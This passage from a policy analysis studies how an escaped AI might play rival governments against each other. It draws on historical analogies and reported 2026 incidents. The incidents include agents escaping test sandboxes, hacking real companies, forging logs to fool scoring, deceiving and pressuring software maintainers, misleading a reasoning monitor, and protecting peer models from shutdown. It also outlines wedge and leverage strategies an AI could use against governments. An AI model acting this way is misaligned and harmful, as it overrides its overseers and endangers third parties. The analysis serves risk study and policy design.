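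Rivalry explains only part of the East India Company's success. Roy points out that Indian rulers were just as practised at intrigue, and that the Company also controlled some of India's richest farmland. It allowed landlords to sell their estates and auctioned the estates of those who failed to pay their taxes, which gave it a steadier income than its rivals had. After its first deals, an AI would need a comparable way to turn its hosts' payments into lasting strength, or it would remain a contractor.

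### Clients who took aid from both superpowers

During the Cold War, some weak states won large concessions from much stronger states that were rivals of each other, without gaining power over them. Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, bought Soviet-bloc weapons in 1955. A few months later, the United States and Britain offered to help pay for a dam at Aswan, partly to keep him from relying on Moscow. The United States withdrew the offer in July 1956, annoyed by his continued dealings with communist countries. The Soviet Union agreed to finance the dam in 1958, and by 1962 Nasser also had an American food agreement worth more than $400 million over three years. North Korea similarly exploited the growing quarrel between the Soviet Union and China, signing defence treaties with both within a week in July 1961.

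Both superpowers aided Egypt because they feared losing it to the other side, and an AI could use the same fear to obtain chips and electricity. But a patron could also decide that the aid was not worth continuing, as the United States did when it withdrew funding for the Aswan High Dam in 1956 and food aid in the mid-1960s. Egypt could survive these withdrawals because it had its own territory, farms and army. An AI with only one host would be much more exposed if that host withdrew its support. However, aid to Egypt never threatened to make it stronger than the superpowers, so they risked money and influence but not their independence.

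### How states split opposing coalitions

In international relations, a wedge strategy is an attempt to break up an opposing coalition or stop one from forming. *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (Crawford 2011) examines the use of concessions to keep one potential opponent out of a fight with another. Germany did this in August 1939, when it promised the Soviet Union eastern Poland and influence over much of the Baltic. Soviet troops invaded eastern Poland that September, and Stalin stayed out of the war in the west while Hitler defeated France. Britain tried to win over Italy in the late 1930s, but Mussolini joined the war on Germany's side in June 1940.

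*Wedge Strategy, Balancing, and the Deviant Case of Spain, 1940–41* (Crawford, 2008) examines why Spain stayed out of the Second World War when German help offered a chance to regain Gibraltar and parts of Morocco. Britain's navy controlled the sea routes that brought Spain food and fuel, so Britain could reward Spanish neutrality every month. An AI that supplied a government with cyber defence would have a similar advantage over a rival that could only promise future benefits.

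Crawford argues in *The Power to Divide* that wedge strategies work best when the divider makes credible offers to its enemies' allies, and that the divider's own alliances can make such offers harder to make. Hitler could offer Stalin half of Poland because he had no Polish ally to object. An AI with a host in Pakistan would have more trouble persuading India to trust it with Indian air defences.

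Izumikawa objects that coercion has succeeded too often in history for Crawford's preference for rewards to be a general rule. He argues that states usually prefer rewards but turn to coercion when they see a grave threat. An AI that expected a coalition to shut it down might likewise turn from offers to threats.

The AI might also benefit from divisions that states have already created among their rivals. *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (Lee, 2022) summarises a discussion of Chinese and Russian efforts to weaken American alliances. If those efforts succeeded, they would also weaken the group of countries most likely to agree on a common response to an escaped AI.

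### When rivals united

Napoleon profited from divided enemies for years. In December 1805 he beat Austria and Russia at Austerlitz, while Prussia stayed out of the war. He then gave Prussia Hanover, a German territory that belonged to Britain's king, and the next summer he offered it back to Britain. The Prussians found out, went to war before their Russian allies could reach them, and lost most of their army within weeks. In 1812 both Prussia and Austria sent troops to help him invade Russia.

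Napoleon lost most of an army of more than half a million men in Russia in 1812. Prussia changed sides in early 1813, and Austria followed in August. Together with Russia and Sweden, they defeated him at Leipzig in October. The following March, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia promised not to make peace separately, and Paris fell later that month.

Hitler's bargain with Stalin lasted 22 months, until Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Winston Churchill, who had opposed communism since the Russian Revolution, promised the Soviets help that evening. Within three weeks, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed not to make a separate peace. The United States, which was not yet at war when Germany invaded, later sent the Soviets about $11 billion in supplies. The Western allies and the Soviets had not come to trust each other, and their partnership broke down soon after they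 won.

Rivals have also cooperated against a much smaller danger. In August 1977, the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed the test site, Western governments put pressure on South Africa, and no test took place. The United States could check the claim itself, so it did not have to trust the Soviet Union. But neither superpower had any use for a South African bomb, and rivals would find it harder to cooperate against an AI that either of them might want to use.

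### What separates the two groups

Many states see a danger and still do too little, which the political scientist Randall Schweller calls "underbalancing". In *Unanswered Threats*, he argues that a government is less likely to act if its leaders disagree about the threat or are fighting each other for power, if society is divided, or if the government fears that acting will bring it down. One of his examples is interwar France, where some conservatives feared the French left more than they feared Hitler.

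His theory fits an AI that offers different things to different people. A defence minister might see it as the country's best weapon while the intelligence chief sees it as an infiltrator. A divided cabinet would probably leave the AI running, so the AI would not have to win that argument.

Conditions between the rivals matter too, as the main cases suggest.

| Case | How visible the danger was | How soon it would do harm | The existing quarrel | What the rivals did |
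|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1519–21 | Low: a few hundred strangers | After the war | Decades of war with the Aztecs | Tlaxcala joined the outsider |
| India, 1757–1818 | Moderate: one power among several | Over decades | Frequent wars and raids | United briefly, then made separate deals |
| Europe, 1805–12 | High | At different times for each state | Old rivalries over Germany | Fought separately or joined Napoleon |
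| Europe, 1813 | High | Immediately | Still present | United |
| Soviet Union and the West, 1939 | High | Later, Stalin hoped | Deep ideological hostility | Stalin made a deal with Hitler |
| Soviet Union and the West, 1941 | High | Immediately | Same as in 1939 | United |

Britain and the Soviet Union came together in 1941 because the danger from Germany had become immediate for Stalin. The bitterness of their quarrel had hardly changed since 1939, and Germany was already widely seen as dangerous then, so neither bitterness nor visibility explains the change. Bitterness matters more when the danger seems distant, as in Mexico, where the Aztecs were a threat every year and the Spaniards were only a possible one.

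A few famous cases can suggest such a pattern but not establish it. The states' chances of winning also differed from case to case. The allies of 1813 knew that Napoleon had just lost an army, whereas states that expect to lose may prefer to make a deal. Napoleon also had little left to offer the allies that they could not take by fighting.

An AI that sells useful services to frightened governments resembles the East India Company in the 1760s. It offers help against a nearby enemy, and any harm it does will come later. It would lose that advantage if it openly attacked several countries at once, so it has a reason to avoid this or to let someone else take the blame.

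Both successful coalitions also formed very late. European states had been fighting revolutionary France and Napoleon for two decades by 1813, and Hitler controlled most of the continent by the summer of 1941. The coalitions could recover because their enemies depended on armies, factories and territory that could be lost. Governments might not be able to recover against an AI that had already spread beyond their reach.

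### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike any historical outsider, an AI can run copies in several countries, advise enemies at the same moment, and survive the loss of any one host. Cortés could be in only one camp, and his expedition would have ended if the Tlaxcalans had killed him and his men in 1520. The Company came closest to an AI's position because it had Residents at several courts. *Weak Ties in a Tangled Web?* notes that in 1799 a Resident's Indian secretary passed on a report that the Peshwa and Sindhia were planning to attack the Nizam and ally with Tipu. A single AI advising all four courts could have learned of the plan firsthand while drafting their letters.

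An AI would also be weaker than these outsiders in important ways. The Spaniards could eat local food, and the Company could recruit soldiers in almost any district it controlled. An AI depends on its hosts for electricity and replacement chips, which they can cut off. Even the Company's more limited dependence on local people nearly ruined it in 1857, when much of its Bengal army mutinied and it lost control of large parts of northern India.

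The Spanish and British outsiders also had powerful home countries behind them. Cortés gained ships, men and horses from later arrivals, including the force sent to arrest him, and he could claim to speak for a distant king. The East India Company could call on British troops and the navy. An escaped AI would have no home country, and its developer, which would know its weaknesses best, would be trying to shut it down.

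Governments also know more than the people of Mexico did in 1519, when the Tlaxcalans had no account of what the Spaniards had done in the Caribbean. Rendall and colleagues point to a public statement in which leading experts ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it.

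Warnings can also fail when the evidence is good. In April 1941 Churchill warned Stalin about German troop movements, and Stalin suspected a British plot to drag him into the war. The Nizam had an even clearer warning when he accepted Company troops in 1798. He had seen what happened to Bengal and Awadh, but he had recently lost a war to the Marathas, and Tipu was still on his southern border.

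## What AI systems have done so far

To exploit rivalry between governments, a misaligned AI would have to get past its developer's limits, deceive people, persuade officials to take risks on its behalf, and work with other AI systems when that helped. In 2026, AI agents did some of this to real people and companies, mostly while developers were testing the agents' hacking ability. The agents were usually just trying to pass the test.

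### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The largest case is the July attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent attacks software to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these exercises, and some had no solution. Each agent was supposed to work alone, on a virtual computer without internet access.

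But the agents could all download software from one shared service, and they found a way to leave each other messages there. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to May 12, during training. OpenAI rebuilt the service after an outage in early July, which erased the messages. The managers in charge did not yet know that agents had been using the service to communicate. By July 8 the agents had a new message board.

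METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. Within hours of the board's creation, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise. They could have submitted it and stopped, but some had read the public paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had found the flag.

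About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data. This gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't check how an agent had found the flag.

Some agents drifted from their own exercises to collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This is power-seeking on a small scale, but the agents' goal was still a passing score, which doesn't require lasting control of anything.

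The agents did try to hide what they were doing, but mostly from the scoring program. Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood researcher, reports in a short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that they learned to make the record show one command while they ran another. More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained such forgeries, all of them small tests that a reader would easily notice. The agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. That is reassuring about their aims, but a better forgery could mislead a person who relied on the same record, even if the agents meant it only for the scoring program.

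The outside investigation has large gaps. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, studied about 1,300 transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also looked almost entirely at July 7–13, before the agents under investigation gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters on July 19. OpenAI's security monitoring detected those agents that day.

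The rates are also weak evidence about ordinary use. METR notes that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so 1,200 is at most about 6 percent of them. During the incident, 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT customers could cut the tendency to break into infrastructure during these exercises more than a hundredfold.

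CNAS had judged that models in 2025 lacked the skill and independence to escape from reasonably secure environments. OpenAI's agents did escape from theirs, by combining several previously unknown security flaws. But OpenAI doesn't describe any agent copying its own weights to an outside computer, which a fugitive system in the scenario would need to do.

### One faulty test and three companies

Most of the other break-ins trace back to Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, one of its exercises asked models to help a dishonest employee steal data from an invented company. The company's name belonged to a real website, and the models had internet access by mistake. In a handful of runs, they attacked the site.

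Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At that upper limit, a developer that ran 100,000 simulations would expect ten attacks. Irregular also regards its customers' disclosures as one underlying problem, so they are not independent evidence that models from different companies misbehave. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes a statement in which Irregular denied that there had been a "sandbox escape". These models used access that people had left open, whereas OpenAI's agents had to create their own.

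Meta, one of the customers, admitted that one of its models had hacked another company after an error by Irregular (Reuters, 2026). *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites one unnamed source who said the model had changed the victim's internal systems.

By September, Google was one of the few leading developers that had not disclosed a lapse of this kind, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), which reported its eventual disclosure. Google's Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies in May. In one run it tried passwords until one worked, and in the other two it used publicly exposed login details, according to *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026). Google said that Gemini stopped once it determined that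 the companies were real, and that Google does not consider the incident misalignment.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) described three cases in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. It gave a similar explanation, treating the cases as closer to operational failures. Anthropic then found a fourth case and searched roughly 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious. Its alignment assessment, published in September, withdrew much of the first explanation.

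All four models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they behaved differently once they reached it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model first convinced itself that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It stopped as soon as it realised its mistake, but when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points, it usually continued the attack. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abandon its task.

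Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It set out to upload a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and it needed an email address to register. It tried to pay for a phone number with other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. Both attempts failed, and it found a free email service instead. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password leaked from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

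Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. To find out whether that belief was causing its behaviour, Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. When the evidence that the internet was real became clearer, the model admitted more often that it might do harm, but it behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the history were much more likely to recognise it as real.

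Anthropic concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment: they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to cause harm to finish a task. It found no hidden goals, no attempt to conceal evidence and no coordination with other agents in the four incidents. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but it has also given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

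The self-serving reasoning may matter more for the rivalry scenario than the hacking. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. An official who read an AI adviser's reasoning to check its threat assessment could be misled in the same way, even if the adviser did not intend to lie.

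In a staged version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time, and only after stating that the setting was simulated. They were right, so it is unclear what they would do on the real internet.

### Moonshot's Kimi K3

Kimi K3, the only Chinese model among these cases, did less than the others and did not try to enter other companies' websites. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that researchers at Frontier Security, an American company, saw the model leave a test environment. Frontier was using free software from the British government's AI Security Institute, which had no part in the test. TNW (2026) compared the model's behaviour to grabbing the answer key as soon as a door opens, and reported Frontier's warning that any capable model with similar access would look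 for such leaks.

Kimi K3 has weaker cyber skills, so a modest escape is roughly what one would expect. But Moonshot cannot quarantine the copies of Kimi K3 that other people are running, as OpenAI could with the weights of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### Deceiving and pressing people

An AISI test in July produced clearer deception than any of Anthropic's four cases. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

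Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). However, most of the actions were part of one long effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so the percentages may make the problem look more widespread than it is.

That agent wanted to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code. A member of the public who also suspected the code opened it in a secure, isolated environment. AISI has found no evidence of real harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

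No one had told the agent to deceive anyone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules, which may have pushed it towards more extreme methods. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. AISI isn't sure when the agent understood that the people were real. Anthropic's finding that Claude never hid its actions doesn't cover this incident, which Anthropic plans to assess separately.

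An AI agent has also tried to gain leverage over a person, on a small scale, by punishing a refusal. In a post on its summer 2026 experiments, Anthropic recalls an autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun, which had offered code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The agent could only embarrass him, but one with stolen private messages could threaten a minister with much worse.

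In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Models became up to 51 percent more persuasive when trained specifically to persuade, and up to 27 percent more persuasive when told which strategy to use. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

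The participants in that experiment were members of the public, discussing questions on which they had little to lose by changing their minds. A defence minister deciding whether to host a foreign AI would have advisers, classified information and a reason to be suspicious. But the loss of accuracy would matter less to a misaligned system than to an honest one, particularly on subjects the minister could barely check, such as a rival's secret weapons.

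### Agents that worked together

The agents on OpenAI's message board divided up the work without anyone telling them to. Some looked for security flaws, others looked for passwords, and they traded expertise for help. One agent with a larger budget than most handed out hundreds of assignments, and METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of the board's assignments while it was active. Agents also ran experiments that put their own scores at risk. Greenblatt describes "sacrificial" agents that deliberately ended their runs so the others could learn how the scoring program worked.

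This fits Carl Shulman's guess that an AI would care little about losing one copy. If a government caught and deleted one, the other copies might consider what they learned worth the loss.

Agents in the group ignored each other's requests to pause and got in each other's way. Some refused to take part because they thought the hacking was unethical, and a few took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Others followed each other too readily. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no permission, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated the message as authorisation and went ahead.

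That last episode suggests an AI could recruit other AIs as well as people. An escaped AI that could communicate with a ministry's AI agents might get them to follow its instructions just by sounding as if it were in charge. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust such instructions.

AISI saw similar cooperation on a smaller scale. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise. It also explained how to reuse accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them.

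None of this is close to an agreement between the AI systems of two rival countries. The agents at OpenAI had little to bargain over, because they came from one developer, had almost the same goal, and could each pass without lowering another's score. The cooperation did extend beyond a single model, though, since Greenblatt's evidence suggests that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity.

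In laboratory tests reported in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) gave models from several American and Chinese companies tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown if done properly. Some models inflated the other model's marks, changed settings to keep it running, or copied its weights elsewhere, though nobody had asked them to protect it.

The researchers wrote these situations, including the records of how the two models had worked together before. A model might have been acting out the story it seemed to be in, or imitating how people in its training data treat colleagues. If it did the same in a real data centre, engineers trying to turn the other system off would face much the same problem whatever the motive. But the experiment cannot show how often such situations would arise, or whether a model would take the same risk for an unfamiliar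 model built by a rival state.

### Rivals in games and simulated crises

The board game Diplomacy comes closer to the bargaining in the scenario. Seven players control the European powers before the First World War, negotiate in private and then move at the same time. They are free to break their promises. In 2022, Meta's system CICERO played 40 games against people in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of players who played more than one game.

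Meta tried to make CICERO, its AI for the board game Diplomacy, honest, but Park, Goldstein and colleagues found in *AI Deception* that it sometimes planned to betray other players and did so. In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to attack England. It then promised to protect England, and told Germany when England believed the promise. So an AI has dealt separately with two rivals and harmed one of them, though in a game that rewards this and against people who expected it.

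Language models without CICERO's specialised training can now play Diplomacy too. In matches that Alex Duffy organised for the publication Every in 2025, OpenAI's o3 drew Claude Opus 4 into a coalition by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow. It then eliminated Claude Opus 4 and won. A system that favours peaceful outcomes may misjudge another system's offers, and an honest AI negotiating for a government would face the same danger.

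In a King's College London study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crisis games. The models signalled intentions they did not mean to carry out and tried to predict what the other side believed. None ever chose to give way, even when losing badly, and threats provoked escalation more often than compliance.

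If real AI advisers behaved like that, governments threatened by an AI would often fight rather than concede, and an AI could easily make two states distrust each other. It is far from certain that real advisers would behave this way, because the models were playing leaders in an invented crisis where nobody could die, and they had no generals or allies to restrain them.

Models may also collude at the expense of the people they serve. Anthropic mentions that Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing in a simulated business exercise and justified doing so, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Two AI advisers that exaggerated threats for each other's benefit would be colluding in a similar way, but would harm governments instead of customers. However, price-fixing helps a firm make money, which was presumably the point of the exercise, so the model was overzealous for its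 client rather than disloyal.

### The parts that are still missing

None of the agents in these incidents approached a government for shelter. They had little reason to, since shelter is no use to an agent whose only goal is to retrieve a flag before its run ends. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence about what a system with lasting goals would do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people using Claude for hacking, surveillance and influence operations that they had planned themselves.

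In the table, "real world" includes tests in which agents reached real people or systems.

| Part of the scenario | Where it has happened | Best example or main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Entering outside systems without permission | Real world | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face |
| Getting accounts, passwords and computing power | Real world, briefly | Mythos 5 failed to buy a phone number |
| Copying weights to another computer | Staged tests | Potter and colleagues' experiments |
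| Surviving for long outside the developer's control | Not shown | The agents above stopped when their runs ended or staff ended them |
| Deceiving people | Real world | AISI's test; the maintainer refused |
| Pressing someone to reverse a decision | Real world | MJ Rathbun's attack on a maintainer |
| Changing people's political views | Experiments | Members of the public, not officials |
| Cooperating with similar agents | Real world | OpenAI's message board |
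| Dealing separately with two rivals | Games | CICERO, as France, with Germany and England |
| A secret pact between rival states' AI systems | Not shown | OpenAI's agents shared a developer and a goal |
| Making one state take the blame for an attack | Not shown | The agents above invented individuals, not a guilty state |
| Seeking power for a lasting goal of its own | Not shown | The agents above were after a task or a score |
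| Offering services to a foreign government | Not shown | No agent above had a use for a host |

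## Measures that would weaken the AI's position

No AI system is yet reported to have offered its services to a foreign government, so governments still have time to agree on how they would respond. The United States and China have made some progress on a line for reporting AI incidents, which could make it harder for a misaligned AI to exploit their distrust. They have done much less to stop governments from bidding for an escaped system.

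### The incident line between Washington and Beijing

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed a hotline for AI incidents a few weeks after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. American officials proposed one in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). That month the two countries also held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the dialogue was part of their trade talks. A quarrel over tariffs could therefore interrupt it.

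Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The next day, however, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another AI dialogue in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. But Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

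In mid-November neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel, which incidents they should report or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

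Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. They would not slow AI development or change the balance of power, and nobody would verify or enforce them. That is a serious weakness if the aim is to limit what either country builds, but it matters less against an AI that uses a rival state as cover for an attack, because the two governments can share what they know about the attack without limiting what they build.

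### What the rivals could tell each other

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh for IAPS, sets out a provisional design for a channel that would carry technical facts about emergencies such as a loss of control, a malfunction or the theft of a model's weights by criminals. Civilian agencies would run it, since governments tend to break off military contacts first when relations worsen. The State Department could lead on the American side, with help from the government's AI testing centre, and China's foreign ministry could work with the country's internet regulator. Officials would also exchange routine messages between emergencies to keep the channel working.

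Karson and Koh would exclude attribution, intelligence and attacks that are clearly the work of the other state from the line between American and Chinese officials. This spares officials from accusing each other, but it could exclude the incidents that matter most here. After an attack like the one in RAND's exercises, American officials who suspected China might treat it as a hostile act and never use the line. The line would be more useful if both sides agreed to report any large attack by unidentified AI agents before deciding who was behind it.

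Such a report need not reveal much. Investigators can calculate a file's "fingerprint", a short string of characters that is the same for every exact copy and reveals almost nothing about the contents. The Americans could send the fingerprints of 40 malicious programs, and Chinese engineers could search their own networks for matches. A developer could send a fingerprint of an escaped model's weights, so that other countries could look for copies without receiving the model. But changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint, so an AI that could edit its own weights would escape this search.

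A match would not prove China's innocence, because China would also have the programs if it had written them. Records from before the attack would be better evidence. Each government could send the other a daily fingerprint of the activity logs from its main data centres. After an attack, the suspected government could hand over the relevant logs, and the other could recalculate the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered them since. A state that planned the attack, or an AI that controlled the logs, could still forge them before the fingerprint was sent, but not afterwards without being detected.

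### Why a warning might not get through

Existing communication lines between the United States and China have a poor record. Karson and Koh recall that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The separate line between the defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University as saying that Chinese officials avoid talking to Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. During that delay, a copy of an AI that was easy to find at first may spread to a dozen countries.

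Routine technical messages might avoid some of this delay, since they commit the leadership to very little. But an official would probably want permission before confirming that an escaped American system is running in a Chinese data centre, because that disclosure would be of great political importance.

Governments may also have nothing to report. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) compares the proposed line with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which were created by a 1987 US-Soviet agreement and send notifications around the clock. Those notifications mostly concern the governments' own actions. In AI, private companies have the information, and American rules leave them largely free to decide what to tell the government. Some of this year's break-ins came to light only because companies reported them. If Washington had learned of Gemini's May break-ins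 only when the public did, in September, an alert to Beijing would have arrived four months late. Al-Sayed therefore considers the line pointless unless states also regulate the companies.

A government could abuse the line by attacking its rival and reporting the attack as a malfunction. The rival could ask for proof, such as the relevant logs and evidence that the faulty system was now off. An AI that had broken into the line's computers could also send false alerts or delete real ones. Officials would need a slower way to confirm the most serious messages, such as sending a diplomat to the ministry.

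AsiaOne also describes proposals from a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to authorize AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a ban on AI systems attacking nuclear command on their own. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the term for different levels of autonomy.

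If both states followed such rules, investigators who found autonomous agents in a nuclear command network would have more reason to suspect an accident or a rogue AI. In the earlier attribution example, if the rules cut the share of state attacks with AI-like traces from 20 to 5 percent, finding such traces would raise the chance that an AI was responsible to 64 percent instead of 31. But a state that broke the rules could also more easily blame its attack on an accident or a rogue AI. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

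### Promises not to host or bargain

To prevent a bidding contest, governments could promise not to host an escaped AI or bargain with it, and to tell each other about any offer it made them. No such promise appears in the public accounts of the US-China talks. The closest proposal is a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Karson and Koh report that Bessent said in May the two countries would discuss it. The protocol would not obviously cover a government that itself sheltered an AI.

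Reporting offers may be the easiest part of the promise to keep, and it would make approaching many governments risky for the AI. If it approached ten governments and each had a 30 percent chance of reporting it, there would be a 97 percent chance that at least one did. An AI that approached only the two most desperate governments would have about an even chance of staying hidden, but it would also have fewer bidders to play off against each other.

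A state would be most tempted to break its promise not to host the AI when it was losing a war. By the earlier rule, a state accepts the AI if the risk of treachery is below (G + qD)/L, where G is the gain, L is the loss, and q and D are the chance and size of the harm from refusing. A penalty P for hosting lowers that limit by P/L. The table keeps G at 10 and L at 100, varies q and D, and compares a penalty of 10 with an ally's protection, which cuts q to 20 percent.

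| The state's situation if it refuses | Highest risk it accepts | With the penalty | With protection instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm: 10% chance of losing 30 | 13% | 3% | 13% |
| Frightened: 60% chance of losing 30 | 28% | 18% | 16% |
| Losing a war: 90% chance of losing 80 | 82% | 72% | 26% |

The penalty almost eliminates the calm state's willingness to host the AI, but hardly affects the state that is losing a war. To have the same effect on that state as protection, which removes the reason for the deal, the penalty would have to be 56, more than five times as large. A promise backed only by sanctions would therefore probably hold only until a government became desperate.

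An ally's promise of protection works only if the ally is willing to fight and the threatened state believes that it is. Belief is even harder to secure when the state fears the country offering protection. A government that expected American domination would hardly feel safe because of a promise of restraint from Washington. It might put more trust in its own share of the computing power, or in inspections that let it see what the Americans were building.

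A host government has little reason to turn the AI off if it expects sanctions to continue afterward. Lifting them is reasonable once inspectors have confirmed the shutdown, but paying the host for its cooperation would encourage other governments to take in a copy of the AI so that they could be paid to remove it.

Under a complete ban on bargaining, governments would have to refuse an escaped AI that offered to reveal where its other copies were or to expose a second misaligned system. Redwood Research's work on deals with misaligned AIs gives reasons to want such offers. A sensible compromise might forbid separate talks and require any government that received an offer to bring in the others, including its rivals, so that the AI could still surrender but could not set one government against another.

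### Better offers to lagging states

A lagging state would have less use for an escaped AI if it could get a trustworthy one elsewhere. Suppose a friendly country's model provides 6 of the 10 units of gain that the frightened state in the table expected from the escaped AI. The highest risk the state would accept falls from 28 to 22 percent, even if it remains just as afraid of its rival. The Sovereign Compute Fund in the AI Futures Project's story was an offer of this kind.

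China already offers something similar for commercial and diplomatic reasons. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. A government that has downloaded a model can keep using it after a quarrel with the supplier, so it is more dependable than a subscription. But if the model later turned out to be misaligned, the supplier could not recall it, and many governments would have the same faulty system.

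American policy towards China has concentrated on denying it advanced chips. AsiaOne reports that in November the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access, including to chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Such rules make it harder for a country to run an escaped AI, but they also increase the country's fear of falling behind. They are most likely to help when a country has few chips and cannot make its own. China already has many chips and is building its own supply, so the added fear may matter more there than the lost computing capacity.

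### Checking an adviser's warnings

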